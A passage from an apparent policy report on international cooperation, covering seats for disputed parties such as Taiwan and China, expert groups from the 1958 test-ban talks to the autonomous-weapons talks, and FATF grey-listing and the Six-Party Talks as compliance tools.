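The candidates differ in how close they are to the Chinese state. A professor can speak fairly freely but may have little influence on policy. An academy inside a ministry can carry a message to officials, but admitting it comes close to admitting the government. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. This gives foreign institutes a single counterpart, but also makes it harder for those institutes to pick the Chinese experts they prefer.

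Adan and colleagues would admit companies only as observers, because the institutes already face criticism for being too close to the firms they test. Companies would join the working groups that need their technical knowledge, but not those that set the network's priorities. The network could also require companies to honour their existing safety promises before admitting them. Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole network early access to unreleased models, since the details could reach a rival state or a member with weak computer security.

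### Arguments over the lesser seat

Governments that oppose a disputed party's claim often fear that giving the party any seat will reward the claim. Beijing has objected even to observer status for Taiwan in UN bodies, and West Germany had a similar worry about East Germany signing the test ban treaty in 1963. There is little evidence in either case that taking part led to legal recognition. Fewer governments recognise Taiwan now than when it joined APEC 35 years ago. East Germany won wide recognition about a decade after the test ban, through an agreement with West Germany.

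A seat does bring political gains. Shih could talk to an American president in Shenzhen, and Taiwanese envoys regularly use APEC summits to meet officials who would not receive them at home. The opposing government will not believe a convener who says the seat means nothing. It is better to admit the gain and limit it, for instance by agreeing on the rank of delegates and adding a without-prejudice clause.

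The opposite complaint is that a lesser seat humiliates whoever holds it. Many Taiwanese dislike the name Chinese Taipei, and the emailed invitation annoyed Taipei more than its practical importance would explain. Yet Taiwan stayed in APEC, and a member of its delegation told Taiwanese television that Taiwan had kept its rights as a full member despite the difficulties (SETN's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026)).

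East Germany and its allies made the other choice in 1972, probably because East Germany had better alternatives than Taiwan. Taiwan has few other forums, so it would have lost a lot by leaving. East Germany had a superpower on its side and good reason to expect full recognition soon. China's alternatives matter in the same way for the proposal to make it an associate in the network of institutes. China is one of the two leading developers of AI and has proposed an AI organisation of its own, so it has little need to accept a lower rank than Kenya's or Canada's, and its officials may see the offer as an insult. Observer seats for individual Chinese scientists avoid comparing China's rank with other countries'.

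Lesser seats may also leave out the people who have to comply. In the cyber talks, states discussed how to protect networks, but one state's objection could exclude the companies that run them. Rules for training would depend even more on private firms. Supporters of state-only talks can reply that a government has legal power over the companies on its territory and can consult them at home. That works for American and Chinese developers if their governments pass on their advice honestly. It works less well for Taiwan, whose government could order its chipmakers to keep records but would have no recognised place in the talks that decided which ones.

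The Pacific fisheries commission and the inspections of Taiwan's reactors both show that a disputed party can take on real duties. Taiwan relies on an American guarantee for the inspections, while the commission also gives it a share in decisions. A government is more likely to carry out rules if it had a chance to point out the impractical ones, so the fisheries model seems better for chips. Beijing might not accept it, though, because it cares more about chips than about fisheries.

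A good seat does not guarantee a disputed party influence over the matter it cares about most. The Fair Observer opinion piece *Taiwan's Fate* contrasts Taiwan's place at the Shenzhen summit with the separate meetings in which the large powers could discuss the island's future. Conveners can't prevent such meetings, but they can promise a disputed party that the forum itself will not discuss its status. Both sides may want this scope exclusion.

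### When a seating formula starts to fail

The first sign of trouble over a disputed party's seat is often a change in the paperwork. Taiwan's 2016 invitation from the World Health Organization came late and with a new reference to one China, and a year later Taiwan lost its seat. Other delegations may think a new wording on a name plate, title or covering letter is trivial, but the parties to the dispute read it as a change in the terms of participation. The chair should ask about any such change at once, before anyone has to defend it in public.

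Selective exclusion is more serious. In 2026 China admitted hundreds of Taiwanese delegates but refused one minister, and the incident was too small for other members to disrupt APEC over it. If hosts kept doing this, full membership would gradually come to depend on the host's permission. Taipei's statement that the case sets no precedent protects its legal position, but it will not discourage the next host unless another member also objects.

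The time delegations spend on the seat is also worth tracking. Seventeen rounds of consultation in two years may be reasonable if they lead to a year of meetings, but would be a bad sign in a small forum that met twice. When third parties begin to make their own attendance depend on the seat, as the Soviet Union did before Stockholm, the convener has a much larger problem than the original dispute and may do better to postpone.

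One objection can also lead to others. Once Russia had blocked Western organisations from the cyber talks, Ukraine had little reason to admit Russian ones, and a rule meant for exceptional cases became a routine way to exclude the other side's applicants. After the first few objections, a chair can still propose a trade in which each side admits the other's applicants.

Whether a disputed party keeps its seat depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Taiwan's observer seat needed a new invitation every year, so the director-general could end it by not sending one. If observers had instead kept their seats until members voted to remove them, Beijing would have had to ask for a vote. It might well have won, but it would have had to make its case openly, and Taiwan's supporters would have had time to bargain.

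## Setting up a task force

After governments have agreed on a scope and on who sits where, somebody still has to do the work. A full meeting of a forum is a poor place for it, because delegates there speak for the record and hurry through a long agenda. Conveners therefore often give the job to a task force or a working group. (The name is no guide to how long a group will last. The Financial Action Task Force, which deals with money laundering, has existed since 1989.)

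The wording of the group's mandate matters a lot. Two groups that worked on nuclear tests got very different results from much the same science. A third group, on autonomous weapons, has just received two more years.

### Six choices

The most important part of setting up a task force is the question it is given. Experts can say whether instruments will detect an explosion of a given size, and they can design a network of instruments, but they can't settle whether the network is good enough, because that depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept. If the mandate contains a word such as "adequate" or "effective", the group has to make this political judgement itself, usually without admitting it. A convener who wants a technical answer should put a number in the question.

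Members can speak for their governments or for themselves. Experts who speak for themselves are freer to follow the evidence, but governments can easily ignore them. Government experts bring official data and access to laboratories, and their agreement makes it harder for their governments to reject the findings later, but they may have instructions to follow. Some governments appoint scientists and tell them to use their own judgement, which works best while the answer has few consequences.

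The chair usually writes the first draft and decides when to end debate on a paragraph. Members tend to want a chair from a country with little at stake, and it helps if the same person stays for years. Rotating the chair is fairer, but each new chair has to learn which compromises have already failed.

A short deadline forces a task force to rely on existing data. A longer one lets it collect new data, but also lets members who prefer the status quo delay. Deadlines work best when the parent body meets soon afterwards and has to make a decision. If missing a deadline only leads to an extension, members soon stop taking it seriously.

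What a task force produces determines how much its members must agree on. A consensus report is hard to disown but often vague, because every member has to accept every sentence. A group that may record disagreements in annexes can finish sooner. Drafting treaty language brings political disputes into the group's work. Some groups instead build and test something, which reduces arguments about whether it is possible.

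Finally, the mandate should specify who must respond to the result, and by when. The Arctic Council's task forces, for example, report to senior officials and through them to ministers. If the parent body decides by consensus, one government can block action on even a unanimous report.

### Geneva, summer 1958

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were willing to stop testing nuclear weapons, but the United States wanted a monitoring system in place first because it feared secret Soviet tests, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first because it suspected that inspectors would be spies. On 31 March, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did.

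President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed such talks as a way to delay a ban on nuclear tests. Eisenhower insisted that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and in May Khrushchev agreed. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Soviet officials took Eisenhower's sentence to mean that the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible at all.

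The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. The experts' mandate was to study whether a control system could detect violations of a test ban, not whether a ban was a good idea. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

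The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, described the task as "purely scientific" and expected no need for political guidance. His department sent three fairly junior observers. The American delegates were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who later led the Soviet side in the treaty talks.

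Nuclear tests in the air and ocean turned out to be easy to detect, because explosions in the air produce sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound travels a long way through the ocean. But a deep underground test can be detected from a distance only by the shaking of the ground, and earthquakes shake the ground thousands of times a year. The experts accepted just one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. To judge how well this would work, they had data from only one underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of September 1957, which had a yield equal to 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

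The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify, and the delegations had not agreed on what that was. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts, with existing earthquake stations to cover underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage at one kiloton.

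The experts estimated that this left 20 to 100 ambiguous events a year, and somebody would have to inspect the sites. Each inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The Western experts wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member, and the conference did not settle the question.

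On 21 August the experts agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's proposal. They declared a "workable and effective control system" technically feasible, within the limits they had described. The next day Eisenhower proposed that treaty talks begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. Khrushchev criticised the conditions but accepted the date. All three nuclear powers rushed to carry out tests before then. The Soviet Union carried out two more in early November, and the moratorium then lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

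This was very fast for arms control. A group with no authority met for seven weeks, and the nuclear powers were negotiating ten weeks after it finished.

### How new data undid the agreement

One of those last-minute test series, the American Hardtack II in October 1958, included several underground explosions. When the talks resumed on 5 January 1959, the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the seismic records from these tests looked bad. The network would reach its 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons, and keeping the limit at five kilotons would require far more posts. Fisk told US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

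Another setback was a calculation by Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He found that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought that a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. The Soviet negotiators asked why anyone serious about a ban would spend money on ways to get around it. They also refused for months to consider the Hardtack data, saying that the Americans had not used the type of seismograph specified in 1958. Fisk answered that no existing instrument met that specification.

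In November 1959 scientists from the three nuclear powers met again as Technical Working Group 2. Much of their argument concerned a formula for the seismic magnitude *M* of an underground explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

- American experts: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet experts: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons the two formulas nearly agree, giving about 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, they give 3.65 and 4.2. The difference matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, so the network would have to distinguish the explosion from them. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000, and the Soviet experts put the number at 3,000 in their final report.

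The formulas differed partly because the two sides used different data. The Soviet experts left out data from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where a layer inside the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept all the data and accused them of distorting the statistics.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. There was so little data that honest people could read it in the way that suited their governments, so the pattern wasn't simply a result of obedience. Hans Bethe, one of the Americans who presented the cavity theory, was an outspoken supporter of arms control. The American terms of reference contained no order to stress disagreement, and there is no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so it attached three national ones to its report.

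The pessimistic American view turned out to be wrong. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true number was about zero. They add that the network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have worked far better than its designers claimed.

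The seismic dispute was not the only obstacle to a treaty. In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, but the two sides still disagreed about inspections, the number of control posts and smaller tests. The conference ended in January 1962, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The 1963 ban did not cover underground explosions, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

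The 1958 experts based their answer on one test, and their governments had not agreed what to do if later tests contradicted it. Fedorov therefore treated the report as binding, while the Americans treated it as a first estimate. If the governments had set a date for reviewing the figures, the Americans could have presented their data without seeming to break an agreement, though the distrust would have remained.

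### Twenty years of the Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists continued to attend occasional expert meetings in Geneva. After one in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian participant, says they wanted a permanent process with a clear mandate from political authorities. The forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976, and the group first met eleven days later.

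The Group had no power to negotiate. Its first mandate was to specify an international system of seismic stations, data links and data-processing centres. It did not have to judge whether such a system would justify a treaty, the question that had divided the experts in 1959, so a government could take part without conceding that a ban was verifiable or desirable.

Governments appointed the members of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Both superpowers and both German states took part in the early sessions, and Australia, Norway and four other countries outside the parent forum joined by invitation. By 1984 the Group had experts from 30 states, including China as an observer, according to its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984). The World Meteorological Organization also took part, and its telecommunications network for weather data could send seismic readings around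 the world cheaply.

The Group started with what countries could already do. Stations would routinely send brief readings, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave. If an event looked interesting, a government could ask for the full recording. In the late 1970s analysts took the readings off seismograms by eye and sent them by telex. Full recordings were many times larger, and governments were slower to agree to share them. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging them regularly only in 1986.

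Three worldwide trials followed, using mostly natural earthquakes:

1. In 1984 participants exchanged only the brief readings, mainly over the weather network.
2. In 1991 they added full recordings and used faster links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the results.
3. In January 1995 a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, began continuous operation, and more than 50 countries eventually took part by running stations, sending data or lending staff.

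For most of this time there were no talks for the Group to assist. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated separately on a full test ban from 1977 until those talks broke off in 1980. Talks on the eventual treaty began only in 1994. The Group survived partly because it could make progress without a political decision. Earthquakes supplied new data every day, so members could test a system for detecting explosions without needing an explosion. Digital instruments and better communications gave each report something to update.

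It also had a sensible way of writing reports. The members adopted the 1984 report unanimously, but the consensus covered only the main text and three appendices with recommendations and technical instructions. Other appendices summarised national research and reflected the views of individual countries, so a delegation could publish its own findings without endorsing a rival's. More than 200 national papers went into the report.

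The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts recorded in a progress report that members still disagreed in 1983. Some wanted to discuss a new trial, but others called this premature before the weather organisation had approved regular use of its network. The organisation then gave its approval, the next report contained draft instructions, and the trial went ahead in 1984. A practical objection like this can go away once somebody solves the problem.

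Continuity also helped. The Group had only two chairs in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, both from Sweden, and one scientific secretary, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal. National laboratories paid for much of the work and got better earthquake data in return, which gave them a reason to stay even if no treaty was ever agreed.

When treaty talks finally began, the negotiators drew heavily on this work. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the three trials "formed the basis" for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as Penney had proposed in 1958. North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the third trial ran until 20 February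 2000, when the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over.

Most of this praise comes from people who belonged to the Group, so it calls for some caution. But the continuity from the trials to the treaty's system is well documented, including the software passed from Arlington to Vienna. The Group had a tested design ready when governments wanted one, but it did not bring about the treaty, which needed the end of the Cold War. Nor could it bring the treaty into force, which still requires ratification by all of 44 named countries. In 2019 the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium reported that VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification, had used the Group as its model for a proposed expert group on nuclear disarmament.

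### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

A third group has spent more than a decade on weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Although it is called a group of experts, any party can send a delegation, and diplomats do much of the talking.

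Both the group and the parties to the convention decide by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2021 a review conference, the parties' main meeting, held about every five years, failed to agree on treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite job of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", preferably by the end of 2025, and reporting to the next review conference in 2026. The phrase worked as a without-prejudice clause, because it let governments help draft rules without saying whether the rules would bind anyone.

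The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026. In October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiating one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to the review conference that it start formal talks on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one of them could have blocked it.

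The conference in Geneva ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom that some formal sessions earlier that week had been cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. The parties agreed on a two-year process in which the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

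The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The group may now draft an instrument, whereas before it could only formulate elements of one. But the governments are divided over whether the rules will bind them, and they have left their experts a question that technical knowledge cannot settle.

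### Do expert groups postpone decisions?

Critics of the autonomous-weapons talks say expert groups let governments look busy while avoiding a decision. A government that dislikes a treaty can easily agree to two more years of study. Meanwhile, weapons with autonomous functions are in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy.

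Khrushchev had made the same charge in 1958. For that conference it was wrong at first, because treaty talks and a testing pause followed almost at once. Eighteen months later it seemed more accurate, because governments that could not agree on inspections had sent their scientists back to argue about seismographs. The scientists could not have ended that delay, because even perfect data would not have settled how many inspectors Moscow would let in.

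An expert group delays a decision only if governments would otherwise have taken it sooner. The United States and Russia still oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons after twelve years of meetings, so they would probably not have accepted them in 2014. The group may have delayed the countries that want a treaty. They could have negotiated one among themselves, as others did on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks under the same convention disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. Each new mandate gives the countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons a reason to stay, because one that includes the largest arms producers would achieve more. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should prepare for a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom.

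The Group of Scientific Experts was open to much the same criticism in 1985. It was nine years old, nobody was negotiating a test ban, and the nuclear powers were exploding bombs underground. But it had just run a worldwide trial that nobody could have run in 1976, and its work would still be useful if politics changed. It is fairer to judge an expert group by such results than by its age. By that standard, the autonomous-weapons group has partly succeeded. Its principles and draft elements would save time in a real negotiation, but they can't show that a rule works, and a government can withdraw its support for a paragraph much more easily than it can deny that a running data centre works.

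### The three groups compared

| | Conference of Experts, 1958 | Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Autonomous-weapons group, since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a control system detect violations of a test ban? | How should a worldwide seismic monitoring system work? | What should an instrument on these weapons contain, whatever its legal status? |
| Deadline | None that mattered; finished in seven weeks | A report under each mandate, with repeated renewals | Report to the 2026 review conference; now two more years |
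| Output | Agreed report with a proposed network | Reports, operating instructions and three trials | Guiding principles and draft elements |
| Result | Talks and a testing pause within ten weeks; technical basis in dispute within five months | Basis for the monitoring system of a treaty not yet in force | No treaty; a mandate to develop an instrument |

The two groups on nuclear tests had questions that their members could investigate, and better instruments or data from more earthquakes could change the answers over time. The autonomous-weapons group also has technical matters to discuss, such as how predictable a system is, but measurements can't settle whether a government should accept a binding rule. If the members of a group mostly disagree about what they want, the convener should take that disagreement to ministers and assign the experts other work.

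The fastest group produced the least durable result because it had no time to gather data, while the slowest produced a working system. But the length of the deadline seems to matter less than whether members have work to do between meetings. Seismologists went home from Geneva to run stations and compare readings, so they came back with something new, whereas diplomats who go home to wait for instructions tend to come back with the same positions.

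The groups also differed in who was waiting for their results. In 1958 Eisenhower made treaty talks depend on the experts' agreement, and he proposed a date for the talks the day after the experts finished. For years nobody was waiting in this way for the results of the Group of Scientific Experts, and it needed to produce work that would stay useful. The autonomous-weapons group reports to 128 governments that must all agree, and some of them would prefer no result, which is an obstacle that a better chair or a clearer question would not remove.

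Three cases can prove very little. Two of them concern the same treaty, and the Swedish researchers designed the second knowing how earlier expert meetings had gone, so those two cases are not independent. Seismology was also an unusually convenient subject, because earthquakes provided free test data every day and civilian seismologists wanted the results anyway. If the Cold War had lasted another twenty years, the Group of Scientific Experts might now be commonly cited as a case where governments kept experts busy and did nothing themselves.

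Even with such thin evidence, a few precautions are worth taking because they require little effort. A mandate can set a date for reviewing the group's figures and require the parent body to answer the report by its next meeting, even if the answer is no. The convener can also settle in advance who will choose the threshold when the experts say it depends on what governments want to detect. Experts in Geneva gave that reply in 1958 about how small a nuclear explosion to detect.

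## Getting states to act without enforcement power

A government can thank a task force for its report and then ignore it. Yet governments do sometimes rewrite their laws, or even shut down a reactor, at the request of a group that cannot punish them. There are four routes by which this happens:

- *Publication*: the group publishes what each government has done, and voters, journalists and rivals use the information.
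- *Peer review*: officials from other countries examine a government's record and question it face to face. The government wants to avoid embarrassment, and its officials may learn something.
- *Market reaction*: banks, investors or customers treat a bad report as a warning and take their business elsewhere.
- *Exchange of step for step*: each side carries out one small promise, checks that the other has done its part, and only then moves on.

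The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) combines publication, peer review and market reaction. The Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme relied on exchange.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the FATF to fight money laundering. Its standards are 40 Recommendations, which say, for example, that banks should find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments. They are not a treaty, but FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network. The FATF describes how it checks them in *More about mutual evaluations* and *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions*:

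1. The FATF's president appoints assessors from several countries. The assessed country has no say in the choice.
2. The assessors spend about four months comparing the country's laws with the 40 Recommendations, and rate it on each one.
3. They visit the country to see whether the laws work in practice. The country has to prove that they do.
4. The country comments on the draft report, but the assessors decide on the text and the ratings they propose.
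5. The members discuss the report in a plenary meeting. They can overrule a rating only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote.
6. A country with poor results, such as bad ratings on 20 or more Recommendations, normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF draws up an action plan with it and asks its political leaders to commit to the plan.
7. Every February, June and October the FATF publishes two lists. The *grey list* names countries that are working through an action plan, and the *black list* names those with the most serious failings.

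The fifth step reverses the usual effect of consensus, because a single member that sides with the assessors can keep their criticism in the report. A country therefore cannot avoid a bad rating just by putting diplomatic pressure on a few friendly governments.

After the October 2026 plenary, the FATF's black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, says that members should end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks, among other measures. The FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of such customers.

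Countries still work hard to get off the FATF's black and grey lists. According to FATF figures in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly named 112. Of these, 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. This is an impressive record for a group that cannot fine anyone, although the figures count reforms and do not measure how much money criminals still launder.

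### What a grey listing costs

The usual explanation is that grey-listed countries fear losing foreign money. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the loss with quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Their main difficulty was that money may leave a country for many other reasons, such as a rise in American interest rates or a downgrade of its credit rating. They had 2,842 candidate variables to control for, too many for an ordinary regression.

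They therefore used a machine learning method called *lasso*. It fits a model to the data but charges a penalty for the size of each coefficient, so variables that explain little drop out. They applied it in three stages:

1. Lasso picks the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Lasso picks the variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of grey-listing while controlling for every variable picked at either stage.

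The second stage matters because a variable that only modestly affects inflows can still distort the result if it is closely tied to listing. Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP around a listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, each fell by about 3 percent of GDP or slightly more. During the global financial crisis, only one in four emerging economies in their data had a larger quarterly fall in total inflows.

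That effect is surprisingly large for a list that requires nothing of banks, and there are good reasons to doubt its exact size. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main regression had been grey-listed, and the quarters around a listing made up about 0.7 percent of the observations. The estimate ranges from 4.8 to 8.2 percent depending on how many quarters count as "around" a listing. In a simpler analysis, the same researchers saw inflows recover soon after the drop. Lasso can also only control for what is in the data. A corruption scandal could frighten investors and attract the FATF's attention at the same time, and the estimated effect of listing would then include the effect of the scandal.

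Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller effect in a newer Inter-American Development Bank working paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* Using data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point, they estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden break when the list was published and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Many banks keep country risk ratings in automated compliance systems and typically update them only when the official list comes out, which would explain the break. After a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows return.

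Other studies have found little or no effect. A recent test with a fuller record of listings found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. One possible reason is that banks learn little from a warning about a client's country, because they have dozens of competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies.

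So a grey listing probably costs some countries money, but nobody knows how much. The threat of listing may work anyway, because a finance minister who believes that investors will leave has a reason to pass the law. But a convener should be wary of relying on that belief, which could weaken if enough ministers noticed that nothing happened to neighbours that were listed.

### Why banks matter more than the list

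Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this kind of pressure works only if investors consider the assessor credible and the countries it monitors are competing for money.

Monaco meets the second condition better than almost any other country, since private banking is a large part of its economy. It joined the grey list in June 2024, and its government announced Monaco's removal on 30 October 2026. Iran, by contrast, has not completed most of its 2016 action plan. American sanctions already keep it out of much of the world's banking system, so leaving the black list would benefit it less.

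Markets also react partly for legal reasons, because some of the governments that use the FATF's work have the enforcement power it lacks. The EU and the United Kingdom use the FATF's lists to draw up their own lists of high-risk countries (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), and banks there can face penalties if they neglect the extra checks that follow.

This pressure falls hardest on countries with little influence. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF (2024) changed its criteria so that the poorest countries will not normally face active review unless they pose a significant risk. It expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

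### Fuel for disablement

In 2003 China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States began talks in Beijing on North Korea's nuclear programme. In 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, and the six states agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action". North Korea nevertheless tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

On 13 February 2007 the six agreed on the first actions. North Korea would shut down and seal its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where it made plutonium, and readmit international inspectors. In return it would receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. If it then disabled its facilities and declared all its nuclear programmes, it would receive energy and other aid worth another 950,000 tons of oil.

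They also set up five working groups, which dealt with:

- denuclearisation, chaired by China;
- energy and economic aid, chaired by South Korea;
- peace and security in north-east Asia, chaired by Russia;
- relations between North Korea and the United States;
- relations between North Korea and Japan.

In principle, progress in one group was not to affect progress in the others. This rule soon proved useful when Japan refused to supply its share of the fuel until North Korea accounted for Japanese citizens it had abducted decades earlier. The other governments continued to deliver theirs.

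Governments can start a market reaction more easily than they can stop it, and one almost ruined the first exchange. In 2005 the US Treasury accused a small bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the authorities in Macau froze about 25 million dollars of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business. In 2007 Washington wanted to return the money to keep the talks alive, but commercial banks were afraid to handle it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank passed it on in June, and North Korea shut down the reactor in July, three months late.

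The exchange then went fairly well for a year. American specialists went to Yongbyon to oversee the removal of equipment and fuel rods. When North Korea thought aid was arriving too slowly, it took out fewer rods each day. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras, while the United States began removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Each side could answer with a step of similar size because it could check what it had received, inspectors by counting fuel rods and North Korea by counting tankers.

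Verifying the declaration was different, because North Korea could not reveal part of its past and wait to see what it got in return. The United States wanted to take samples at Yongbyon, which could show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and to visit sites that were not in the declaration. North Korea also had a recent reason for caution, because American officials said they had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the reactor records it had handed over.

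In August 2008 the United States delayed taking North Korea off its terrorism list until North Korea accepted a verification plan. North Korea responded by halting the disabling of its nuclear facilities and starting to restore them. The United States then removed it from the list in October, based on a partly oral understanding that included sampling, but in November North Korea denied agreeing to sampling. A meeting in Beijing in December failed to produce a written protocol. By then North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised aid.

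In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the Six-Party Talks and expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear weapon in May, and the talks have never resumed.

Verification may not have been the only cause. South Korea had a new and less generous president, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, had fallen seriously ill, and North Korea may never have intended to give up its weapons. But the working groups could organise an exchange only while both sides could see and reciprocate each step, and they could not make North Korea take a step it considered too dangerous.

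### High compliance with easy promises

Governments keep most of their international promises, and few treaties contain serious penalties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that governments mostly break agreements because the text is unclear, they lack money or trained staff, or circumstances have changed. They therefore recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness. Openness can deter even deliberate violations, because a government gains less from a violation that others will quickly discover.

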